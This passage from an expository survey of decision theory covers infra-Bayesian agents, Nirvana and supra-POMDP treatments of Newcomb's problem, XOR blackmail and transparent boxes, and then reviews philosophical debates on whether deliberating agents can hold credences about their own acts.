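where U is her utility and the minimum runs over all environments e in the set. She then chooses the policy with the highest V. If the hypothesis is true, her expected utility is at least V(π), whatever the world does in the respects that the hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy gives this guarantee as the reason for reasoning from the worst case.

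*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, perhaps a hostile one, resets both probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always plays the second machine. She does so even if the first has been paying better, since she can't learn anything about the next round from past ones. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the possible pairs of probabilities. A uniform prior would also lead her to the second machine, but some other priors would not.

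### What the agent keeps after an observation

Infra-Bayesian agents are updateless because they still take into account the possibilities that an observation rules out. After an observation, each distribution in the set becomes a pair (m, b). Here m contains the original probabilities of the histories that are still possible, not rescaled to add up to 1, and the constant b is the expected utility from the histories that the observation ruled out. The value of the pair is the expected utility under m, plus b.

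The driver in the desert, who rescues a man only if she expects him to pay, illustrates the effect of the infra-Bayesian update. Suppose surviving and paying is worth 0.4 to him, surviving without paying is worth 0.5, and dying is worth 0. The driver predicts his choice correctly 99% of the time. Before she arrives, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Once he is in the city, ordinary conditioning would rescale both probabilities of rescue to 1, so he would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and refuse. The infra-Bayesian update leaves the weights at 0.99 and 0.01 and adds a constant of 0 for the histories in which he died. He still compares 0.396 with 0.005, so he pays.

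### One environment for each policy

This calculation took it for granted that the chance of rescue depends on the man's policy. Kosoy and Appel also wanted to express such problems with environments that respond only to acts, because these are the environments that theories of learning usually deal with. Their method for Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor, is as follows:

1. List the agent's possible policies, which here are "one box" and "both".
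2. For each policy, make an environment in which the predictor has already forecast that policy and filled the opaque box accordingly. The forecast policy is now written into the environment.
3. If the agent's act contradicts the written policy, send her to "Nirvana", an imaginary outcome of infinite value.
4. Put the environments into one set and judge each policy by its worst case.

| | "One box" written in | "Both" written in | Worst case |
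|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box has the better worst case. Nirvana affects the result only by making every wrong forecast too good to be the worst case, which leaves just the environment where the written policy is the agent's own.

The worst-case rule alone would have recommended two-boxing, because with the real payoffs in place of Nirvana, the worst outcome is $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

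### Contradictions as missing probability

Learning theory mostly assumes bounded rewards, so infinite rewards fit badly with it. A later version of infra-Bayesianism avoids them by allowing probabilities to sum to less than 1. It gives each outcome a loss, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and the agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

The model is called a supra-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent does not see the whole state. In this case the state is a pair, consisting of a policy and the observations so far. The agent sees the observations but not the policy. Each episode runs like this:

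1. The policy in the state may be any policy at all, with no probabilities attached.
2. If the agent's act agrees with the policy in the state, the next observation has the probability that the original problem gives it under that policy.
3. If her act contradicts the policy in the state, all the probability on that branch vanishes.
4. When the episode ends, the next one starts from step 1, possibly with a different policy in the state.

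The probabilities of the outcomes may now add up to less than 1, and one can read the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. The theory's term for such an incomplete distribution is a "contribution". A "supracontribution" is a closed and convex set of contributions that includes the one with no probability anywhere, and that also includes, for each of its members, every contribution that is nowhere larger. The expected loss for a supracontribution Θ is

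max Σ θ(x) × L(x),

where θ ranges over the members of Θ, the sum runs over the outcomes x, and L(x) is the loss. A branch that has vanished adds nothing to the sum, so it counts as if it had ended in the best possible outcome.

For Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000. If the state contains "one box", a one-boxer loses 0. If it contains "both", her choice has probability 0 and adds no loss, so her worst case is 0. A two-boxer's worst case is 1, when the state contains "both".

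### XOR blackmail

The model gives the same advice as EDT in Newcomb's problem, but different advice in XOR blackmail. In this version, the agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what she will do. He writes to her if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay.

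If her policy is to pay, the letter comes whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time. If her policy is to refuse, it comes only when there are termites. Her policy affects when she gets a letter but has no effect on the termites. With a loss of 1 for the termites and 0.001 for the payment, the expected losses are:

| | State contains "pay" | State contains "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
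| She pays | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| She refuses | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the top right cell, the letter comes only if there are termites. She pays, which contradicts the state, so that 1% of the probability is removed, leaving only the 99% with no letter and no loss. In the bottom left cell, the letter comes 99% of the time and she refuses, which contradicts the state, so that 99% is removed, leaving only the 1% with termites and no letter.

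Refusing has the smaller worst-case loss. A policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. CDT refuses, but EDT recommends paying once the letter has arrived, because paying is then proof that the house is sound. The supra-POMDP therefore gives the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem and the same answer as CDT in the blackmail problem. It pays in counterfactual mugging, where EDT and CDT both refuse. FDT gives the same answers as the supra-POMDP in all three problems.

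### The transparent boxes

When both boxes are transparent, the model's success depends on which of the agent's responses the predictor forecasts.

Suppose first that a perfect predictor leaves the second box empty if and only if it expects her to take both boxes on seeing it empty. Her best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. She then always finds it full and earns $1,001,000, so she never has to leave with nothing. The supra-POMDP recommends this policy. If the state contains a policy of taking both boxes when the second is empty, the second box is empty, and she contradicts the state as soon as she takes only that box.

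The model goes wrong under MacDermott and colleagues' rule, in which the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the second box full. In the table, "both/one" means taking both boxes if the second is empty and one if it is full, and the other policies are named the same way.

| Agent's policy | State has one/one (box full) | State has one/both (box empty) | State has both/one (box full) | State has both/both (box empty) | Worst case | What the policy really earns |
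|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | vanishes | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| one/both | vanishes | $0 | vanishes | vanishes | $0 | $0 |
| both/one | $1,000,000 | vanishes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both/both | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst-case rule ranks both/one and both/both as equally good, although both/one actually earns a thousand times as much. It also ranks one/one below both/both.

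The error comes from the $1,000 in the row for both/one. In that cell the predictor has wrongly forecast that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it has left the box empty. She could prove the forecast wrong only by taking one box on seeing the million, but because of the forecast she never sees it. She sees the empty box and takes both, as specified in the state, so nothing she does contradicts the state and no probability vanishes.

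### Adding noise

Now suppose the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, say 1% of the time for an agent who would take both boxes on seeing it full. A wrong forecast then has some chance of putting her in front of a full box, where she can contradict it. If contradictions lead to an infinitely good Nirvana, even this small chance makes the wrong forecast infinitely good for her. The worst case is then always a correct forecast, so both/one wins.

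With vanishing probability, the noise is not enough in a single round. Let the loss be 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and about 0.999 for $1,000. The worst state for both/one and both/both is still the one that contains both/both, so each policy has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989. The remaining 1% adds no loss for both/both because she gets the largest prize, and none for both/one because the branch vanishes.

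Repetition breaks the tie, because a contradiction in any round deletes the whole history, including the losses from earlier rounds. Over two rounds, the worst average loss is 0.99² × 0.999 ≈ 0.979 for both/one but still 0.989 for both/both. Over 1,000 rounds, the average loss for both/one is at most about 0.04, whatever the mixture of right and wrong forecasts. As the number of rounds grows, this bound falls towards 0.001, the loss from getting $1,000,000 every time.

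The rescue in the desert shows how much the value of Nirvana matters when there is only one round. If the written policy is "refuse", the driver still takes the man to the city 1% of the time, and if the man pays there, he contradicts the written policy. If Nirvana is worth N, the worst case for paying is the smaller of 0.396 and 0.01 × N. The worst case for refusing is 0.005, provided N is at least 0.5.

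- If N is 100, he compares 0.396 with 0.005, as he should.
- If N is 1, he compares 0.01 with 0.005. He still pays, but he values the policy at a fraction of what it is worth.

In the second case, he would choose the worse option in a slightly different problem. If he could instead walk to a shelter and be sure of an outcome worth 0.1, he would do so, although paying the driver is worth almost four times as much.

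### When the model's best policy is really the best

Of these problems, the model gets wrong only the one that violates a condition called pseudocausality. A problem satisfies this condition if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy that can produce only histories compatible with π* is also optimal. In other words, any policy that differs from π* only in situations that never arise under that policy must also be optimal.

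The version with a perfect predictor who goes by what the agent would do on seeing a full box violates this condition. Its optimal policies are one/one and both/one, and neither can serve as π*. An agent that follows both/both always sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as both/one would, yet earns only $1,000. An agent that follows one/both always sees an empty box and takes only that box, as one/one would, and earns nothing. With noise, an agent that follows both/both sometimes sees a full box and takes both, which both/one would never do, so the condition holds.

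It can be proved that if a problem satisfies pseudocausality, the smallest worst-case loss in its supra-POMDP converges to the smallest loss in the original problem as the agent gives later episodes more and more weight. Policies that are optimal for the supra-POMDP in this limit are also optimal for the original problem.

Kosoy leans towards not blaming the agent for this failure. An agent who learns has to discard a hypothesis once she sees something it rules out, and then act on her other hypotheses. On this view, it is unreasonable to expect her to keep acting on the discarded one. Kosoy would therefore count a decision problem as fair only if it is pseudocausal. This argument fits an agent who has come to expect an empty box and is surprised by a full one. It is less convincing for an agent who already takes one box whenever she sees the million, because she sees it in every round and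 nothing impossible has happened to her. Her problem is that the model guarantees only $1,000 for a policy that is earning her $1,000,000.

Giving the agent a small chance of doing the opposite of what she intends also restores pseudocausality. The predictor knows when this will happen and fills the second box according to the act it then expects. Suppose it wrongly believes that she always intends to take both boxes. When her intention will be reversed, it expects her to take only the second box, so it fills that box. She sees the million and intends to take only that box, which contradicts the intention written into the environment, so the predictor's error now has some chance of being revealed.

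### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

The same distinction applies to hypotheses, which Kosoy and Appel sort by how the agent's policy can affect what happens to her. Each kind has its own natural set of states.

| Kind of hypothesis | What a state contains | How the policy matters | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A rule that gives an observation for every history and act | Only through the acts | Ordinary environments |
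| Pseudocausal | A "destiny", which is a complete history of acts and observations | Acts that contradict a destiny rule it out | Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging |
| Acausal | A policy, together with a destiny that the policy could produce | In any way at all | All of these, and the perfect predictor who goes by the full box |

A hypothesis is pseudocausal only if a wrong forecast never leaves the agent worse off than a correct one, assuming she gets the best possible outcome wherever she contradicts the forecast. The table for XOR blackmail passes this test. An agent who pays has a loss of 0.01099 if the blackmailer forecasts her correctly and 0 if he does not, and an agent who refuses has a loss of 0.01 either way. The perfect predictor who goes by the full box fails the test, because an agent with the policy both/one gets $1,000,000 from a correct forecast but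 can get only $1,000 from a wrong one.

If contradictions are infinitely good, any positive chance of exposing a wrong forecast is enough to pass. If their value is finite, the chance must be large enough to make up for the harm the wrong forecast does.

The supra-POMDP has this limitation because the agent affects it only by acting, even though its states contain a policy, as the states of acausal hypotheses do. Appel proves that any sufficiently well-behaved model of this type, run forward from a fixed set of starting states, yields a pseudocausal hypothesis (apart from a rescaling), whatever its states contain. To get an acausal hypothesis, the agent must first restrict the starting states to those that contain her own policy. In the table for the full box, this would leave only the diagonal cells, so each policy's worst case would equal what it really earns. Putting the policy into the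 state is therefore not enough to capture every predictor; the agent must also be able to suppose that she has a certain policy before she has done anything, much as updateless EDT conditions on the rule.

### An agent that plays Newcomb's problem

The slot-machine example comes from what *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calls the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. The researchers also ran their agent on Newcomb's problem with these payoffs:

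| | Forecast "one box" | Forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 11 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor reads p. If its accuracy is A, it forecasts one-boxing with probability q = p(2A − 1) + (1 − A). A perfect predictor therefore forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 ignores the policy. The agent's average reward is

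10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10A + p(20A − 11).

This increases with p when A is above 0.55 and decreases when A is below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5.

The worst-case rule has no visible effect here. The researchers gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and they state that the worst case reduces to an ordinary expected value when the set has only one member. They describe no Nirvana device or set of written policies for this experiment. Since the payoffs and the accuracy are known, maximising the formula above can produce the same behaviour. The agent one-boxes because it compares whole policies and lets the forecast vary with them, as one can also do in Bell and colleagues' Newcomblike decision processes.

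The researchers write that their agent picks the optimal act "for the correct reason", unlike a follower of EDT. This experiment cannot show the difference, because EDT also switches between two-boxing and one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55 when the prizes are 1 and 10. XOR blackmail would have been a better test. They also report that the agent behaves optimally in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version, and a coordination game, some of which require it to randomise.

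The worst-case rule does matter in another of their experiments, which has no predictor. One of two slot machines pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The researchers measured regret, the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

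| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Bayesian agent's median regret | Infra-Bayesian agent's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

These figures are for Bayesian agents that always choose the machine that currently looks best. Caution protects the infra-Bayesian agent from a badly wrong prior, but loses it about 39 units when the world is almost always safe.

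### Whether Nirvana is only a way of crossing out cases

A critic objects that Nirvana is artificial. The modeller adds cases in which the predictor is wrong, gives them infinite value, and then relies on the worst-case rule to ignore them, when she could have excluded them at the start. The critic concludes that infra-Bayesianism contributes nothing to the solution of Newcomb's problem, and takes its failure with the transparent boxes as confirmation that its results only reflect the modeller's assumptions.

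The version with vanishing probability needs no imaginary reward, but it still counts a missing branch as a loss of 0, so this alone does not answer the critic. Appel's better answer is that the value of a contradiction follows from translating one kind of hypothesis into another.

A hypothesis can describe the world from outside, with the agent's act as one fact among many, or it can take her act as an input and return the consequences. To convert the first kind into the second, which she can use for choosing, she updates it on each act in turn. Possibilities in which she does something else then become contradictions, which must be given a value. The value of a set is the minimum over its members. A contradiction leaves the set empty, and by the usual mathematical convention the minimum of an empty set is the highest value on the scale, which is also called Nirvana.

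Appel also shows why counting the excluded possibilities as 0 instead of 1 would work badly. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, one giving an act a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, and the act would bring a utility of 0.5 under both. If the excluded possibilities counted as 0, the values would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the worst case would come from the distribution under which the agent was unlikely to perform the act. If they count as 1, the values are 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the worst case comes from the distribution under which she was likely to perform it, which is the more sensible one to use when judging the act's consequences.

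This explains why contradictions should count as good, but the critic is still right about a single round of Newcomb's problem. The modeller has to specify how the predictor responds to each policy, and anyone with that information can compare the policies directly. The problem also gives no reason to prefer worst-case reasoning, since an agent who judged policies by their best case would take one box too if contradictions counted as infinitely bad.

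Appel proves that adding Nirvana as a possible observation turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one with exactly the same values. Problems with predictors then take the same form as problems without them, which helps with learning because an agent can consider both kinds while she learns which she is in. If her hypotheses include the supra-POMDP for Newcomb's problem, she must learn to take one box to have low regret over many rounds. Bell and colleagues' learners, by contrast, drift towards taking both boxes. But low regret is a requirement for a learning algorithm, and proving that it follows from one-boxing does not supply an efficient algorithm.

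### Acts that the agent is sure she will not perform

Counting contradictions as good has the side effect of making an act look attractive merely because every distribution in a hypothesis makes it improbable.

Appel illustrates this with a variant of the cosmic-ray problem, in which an evidential agent avoids the better act because she associates it with a fault in her brain. Going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but either is worth 0 if a cosmic ray caused it. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent's hypothesis is a single distribution, with a 0.999 probability that she goes left normally and a 0.001 probability that a ray makes her go right. The values are

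- left: 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006
- right: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

so she goes right. This is the better act, but she chooses it only because she was almost certain that she would not. It resembles Nesov's rule of "playing chicken with the universe", except that it applies to acts that are merely unlikely as well as to those she can prove she will not perform. The same arithmetic would recommend launching nuclear weapons to an agent who was confident that she never would.

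Appel's remedy is to use a set with at least one distribution for each act. The hypothesis gains a second distribution, with a 0.999 probability that she goes right normally and a 0.001 probability that a ray makes her go left. The worst case for each act now comes from the distribution that makes that act likely. Left is still worth 0.4006, and right is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005. She goes right because it is better, and a disastrous act would keep its low value however unlikely she was to choose it. This works only if she does not settle on any single probability for her own act.

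## Disputed point: whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own acts

Some philosophers would apply Appel's condition to everyone, and hold that no deliberating agent should have act credences. If they are right, Jeffrey's model relies on credences that a deliberating agent should not have. It defines the probability of a full box given one-boxing as P(full and one box) ÷ P(one box), and the denominator is an act credence. Savage's model assigns no probabilities to acts, and rationality would then require leaving them out.

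A ban on act credences would also rule out some other credences. If a predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who thinks the opaque box is 50% likely to be full must have a credence of 0.5 in one-boxing, so an agent with no act credence can have no credence about the box's contents either. CDT doesn't need that credence in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better however likely the box is to be full. But it does need a credence about Death's location in Death in Damascus, where the better act depends on how likely Death is to be in each city. Hájek gives an everyday example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Under the ban, he can have no credence that she will worry.

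In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates two claims. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Isaac Levi defends both, and summed up the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi applies this only to the choice she is making now, and allows her to predict her later choices as she would predict anyone else's.

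### Betting on one's own act

A standard way to measure someone's probability for an event is to offer her bets on it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains. If $45 is both the most she would pay for the ticket and the least she would sell it for, her probability of rain is 0.45. This ratio of price to prize is her betting rate, and for small sums it should not depend on the size of the bet.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977, long before his reflexive models, that this method fails for one's own acts. Suppose an agent prefers act B to act A by 4 units of utility, and someone offers her a bet that she will do A. She can guarantee a win by doing A, so the bet adds its net gain to the value of A. She should buy it if the gain is more than 4. The first two bets below are Rabinowicz's.

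| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | Buys the bet and does A |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | Declines the bet and does B |
| 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 5 | Buys the bet and does A |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | Declines the bet and does B |

The first two bets have the same odds, but she accepts only one of them. She also accepts the third, which would suit only someone at least 95% sure of A, and rejects the fourth, which would suit anyone more than 25% sure. We can infer from her choices how much she prefers B to A, but not how likely she thinks she is to do either.

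*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) starts with an agent who already prefers A to B. She can buy a ticket that pays 10 if she does A, and then do A, so she loses nothing at any price up to 10. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1, however slight her preference. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do A, and by the weak thesis B is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, so a rule to choose the best option would never exclude anything. Levi concludes that she should not have act credences that guide her choices. He calls act credences that don't guide her choices useless, but does not call them incoherent.

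Rabinowicz objects that Levi has put a price on buying the ticket and doing A together, not on the ticket alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Likewise, the agent may be willing to buy the ticket and do A, but unwilling to pay 10 for the ticket alone, since she would lose the 10 if she did B. Levi replies that she controls both whether she buys the ticket and whether she does A. If she doubts that she will do A, he argues, she is treating it as something that may happen to her and is no longer deliberating about it.

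Levi seems right that the bet and the act form one decision here, but this only makes the bet a bad way to measure the agent's beliefs. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win $1 million for doing so, he would expect to lie awake. The bet would change his credence, and we should not infer that he had none before. Rabinowicz adds that a bet on what someone will do next week also gives her a reason to do it, so a similar argument would rule out credences about future acts, and Levi allows those.

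Hájek also denies that certainty about what she will do leaves an agent without options. She may be certain that she will choose the best act without yet knowing which act is best. Until she works this out, each act remains a serious possibility for her.

### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn's other argument is that an agent's credences about her own acts play no role in her choice. She chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". This is true of Jeffrey's desirabilities, since an act's own probability cancels out when its desirability is calculated.

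Some theories do use the agent's probabilities for her own acts. Hájek points to Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent repeatedly raises her credence in acts that look better than her current average prospect. If the man in Damascus starts out confident that he will stay, fleeing looks better, so his credence that he will flee rises. As it rises, fleeing loses value. He stops when his credence in staying reaches 0.5005, where the two acts are equally good. In a theory that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius built on this model, these final credences are the decision itself. Game theorists also use players' probabilities for their own acts to define some kinds of equilibrium.

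Levi accepts that his thesis conflicts with Jeffrey's theory and with causal decision theory, and he rejects both theories. He also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. As Levi reads the story, it gives the probability of each choice given each forecast. To work out the probability of a forecast given a choice, the agent must first have probabilities for the forecasts, and these, together with the probabilities in the story, fix her credences about her own acts. Neal's version of the story instead gives the probabilities of forecasts given choices directly. Rabinowicz notes that evidential decision theory needs only these probabilities.

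### A bonus for choosing irrationally

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, argues against an agent assigning credences to her own acts by analogy with the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). In his example, Adam can take one box containing $10, or two boxes containing $20 in total. Mr. Z., who is honest and reasons perfectly, promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally.

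Without the promise, taking both boxes is rational, so Adam considers taking only one to earn the bonus for acting irrationally. But giving up $10 for $100 is rational, so he would not earn it. If he then takes both boxes in the hope that this has become the irrational choice, he again has a good reason for his choice and forfeits the bonus.

Gaifman answers that Adam cannot use the promise as a reason, so he should ignore it and take the $20. The promise is useless only to someone who is choosing for reasons. It still has meaning, because a person who took one box on a whim would earn the bonus, and an onlooker could say so.

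The general rule is Gaifman's acyclicity principle, under which reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options but not to the choosing itself. He makes an exception for choices meant to tell other people something, such as meeting a friend at the airport to show affection. An estimate of how likely one is to choose an option refers to the choosing, so the principle excludes it from deliberation. If Adam decides to toss a coin, he may still give heads a probability of one half, because his choice was to toss the coin and what follows only carries out that choice.

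In a second puzzle, which involves a predictor, Eve is deciding whether to lend money to an acquaintance. By her own probabilities lending is worth 8.9 units, but by those of Cassandra, an expert adviser, it is worth −3.3. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 80%, which makes lending worth −0.86, so she should refuse. But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend. Refusing would prove this prediction wrong and reduce Cassandra's weight to 70%, which makes lending worth 0.36. Lending would improve Cassandra's record and make refusing look right again. Gaifman stops the cycle by forbidding Eve to use her choice as evidence about the expert who is guiding that choice. Under this rule, she should ignore the prediction that she will lend, and refuse.

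The principle requires an agent's acts to be probabilistically independent of any event that she thinks her choice has no bearing on. If she thinks her choice has no bearing on the contents of the opaque box, she must give a full box the same probability whichever act she considers, and she should take both boxes. Gaifman recommends taking one. He imagines playing thousands of rounds and watching one-boxers get rich, and thinks that nobody could then maintain that the choice has no bearing on the contents, even though they were settled in the past. The recommendation depends on what "bearing" means, so the principle alone does not decide Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist can accept the principle and still take both boxes.

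Gaifman is more critical of cooperation between similar players in the prisoner's dilemma. He objects that the argument "We reason alike, so if I cooperate, he will too" refers to the agent's own choosing. It also undermines itself, because once the agent is sure that the other player will cooperate, she does better by defecting. In his view, she may rely on a correlation only if independent facts establish one. Lewis thought that even a rough similarity between the players could be enough, but Gaifman compares them to two identical coins in separate rooms. Over many tosses the coins land heads about equally often, but the result of one toss is no evidence about the other. This objection is fair for players who are merely alike, but it has less force for exact copies running the same deterministic program on the same input, because their acts always match.

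### Beliefs that do not justify the act

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, agrees with Levi that an agent's credences about her own acts never justify an act, so it is bad reasoning to think "I will probably do this, so I should". But Joyce thinks agents need these credences for their decisions to cause their acts. To see herself as free to take one box, an agent must believe that deciding to take it will make her take it. Joyce also thinks she reaches a decision by forming a belief about what she will decide.

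Joyce argues that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling, so she can become more confident that she is deciding on an act because it looks desirable. Ordinarily this would be wishful thinking. But as she comes to see one-boxing as the better act, she becomes more confident that she is deciding on it, and this confidence is itself evidence that she is. When she is certain, she has decided. Until then, she may ignore any other evidence about what she is likely to do, such as how she chose last time.

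Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. They start from Frank Ramsey's definition, from the 1920s, of degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. On this definition, a person has no degree of belief about a bet she is still deciding whether to take, for the reason shown in the betting table. What Joyce calls a belief about her decision, Ramsey would call an intention. Joyce and Ramsey both think it need not follow from prior evidence about her.

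### What survives of the thesis

Hájek objects that act credences would have to vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends, although the agent has learned nothing that would justify either change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% sure now, and she has not yet arrived at another figure. Someone could still call the 75% she remembers a "credence". In that sense a deliberating agent can have act credences too, but they no longer guide her in the usual way.

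Liu and Price think a more interesting claim survives, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. They argue that someone who is still making up her mind will find out what she is going to do by deciding, and that this displaces studying herself as she would study a stranger. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather rather than her own mind. Similarly, if you ask her what she is going to do, she normally thinks about what would be best to do. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks at breakfast whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today. For a guest who is still undecided, the second question only repeats the first.

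This claim allows an agent to have credences about her own acts but restricts where they can come from. The man in Damascus may use the credences he forms as he leans toward one choice and then the other, but while he deliberates he may not settle what he will do by looking up how often men like him have fled. The claim also does not affect the probability of a full box given one-boxing, so it gives neither side an advantage in Newcomb's problem.

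Even this restriction may be too strict for people who have reason to distrust themselves. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the case against self-prediction supports the claim that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some authority over someone who expects to fall short of them, but does not support a complete ban on using self-prediction in deliberation.

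### An agent who is part of nature

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, asks what an agent should believe if she regards herself as part of the natural world. He requires that the agent's model of the world include everything she reasons about, treating propositions about herself like any others, and that it contain only what she thinks might really be the case. Savage's framework does poorly by these requirements because it assigns no probability to her choice. Jeffrey's comes close to meeting them, but it does not say which propositions are her options, so the modeller has to specify them.

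Herrmann fills this gap with "desirability tracking". Roughly, an agent sees herself as controlling something if her probabilities for the alternatives rise and fall with how desirable she finds them. If she hears that the red wine is excellent, her probability of drinking it rises, so she sees that choice as up to her. If she hears that a sunny day would be worth more to her than she had thought, her probability of sunshine stays the same, so she doesn't see the weather as up to her.

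Levi holds that an agent who predicts her act has stopped treating it as under her control, while Herrmann holds that the act counts as under her control because of the way she predicts it. Herrmann's account has an advantage for agents who must learn what they can influence, because they do not need to be given a list of options first.

### Which frameworks need act credences

EDT can still be applied if an agent cannot assign probabilities to her own acts. Jeffrey's model needs those probabilities only because it defines conditional probability as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Ramsey had already remarked that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without having any in p, and Hájek also prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Levi accepts theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option.

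| What the theory needs | Where |
|---|---|
| Act credences, or credences about the agent's own policy | Jeffrey's original model; Skyrms's model of deliberation; CDT in Death in Damascus; Self-AIXI; the joint beliefs in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* |
| Only conditional probabilities given an act or policy | EDT and updateless EDT, if conditional probabilities are basic; the test of ratifiability |
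| Neither | Savage's model; CDT in Newcomb's problem, where the probability of a full box cancels out; FDT and Dai's updateless theory; Newcomblike decision processes; the infra-Bayesian model with a policy in the state |

The theories in the last row either treat the act or policy as an input or as something the agent sets, or leave its probability unspecified. The act probabilities in a Newcomblike decision process describe how the agent's policy randomises, not what she believes about herself.

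If EDT moves to the second row, the agent has no credences about her own acts. She can still rank taking one box above taking two, but while deliberating she can no longer calculate the value of facing the problem, because Jeffrey defines that value as an average weighted by those credences.

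## Disputed point: what the predictor reads, and which predictors are possible

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's accuracy but not its method. Anyone who models the problem has to assume a method, and the frameworks often disagree because they assume different ones. The predictor might rely on traits that correlate with the choice, read or sample the probabilities in the agent's policy, run a copy of the agent, or somehow respond to the act itself.

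| What the forecast depends on | Would it have been different if her policy had been different? | Would it have been different if only her act had been, through a slip? |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, such as schooling | No | No |
| The probabilities in her policy | Yes | No |
| What a copy of her does | Yes | No |
| The act itself | Yes, if the act changes too | Yes |

CDT uses the last column, while updateless CDT and Newcomblike decision processes use the middle one. EDT uses neither, because it requires only that the act and the forecast match among people like the agent, which they do in every row.

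### A predictor that goes by traits

Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could build this kind of predictor today. It sorts people into categories, for example those who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. It then needs to know what share of each category takes one box. Answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to this, so the predictor has to deceive people at first:

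1. Tell a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of accuracy R, and fake the evidence for this.
2. Record their choices and work out what accuracy the categories would really allow.
3. If that is less than R, try again with new people and a lower R, until the announced accuracy is achievable.
4. Run the real problem at that accuracy.

The announced accuracy affects what people choose, so there might be no figure above 0.5005 that would be true once announced. He thinks this is unlikely.

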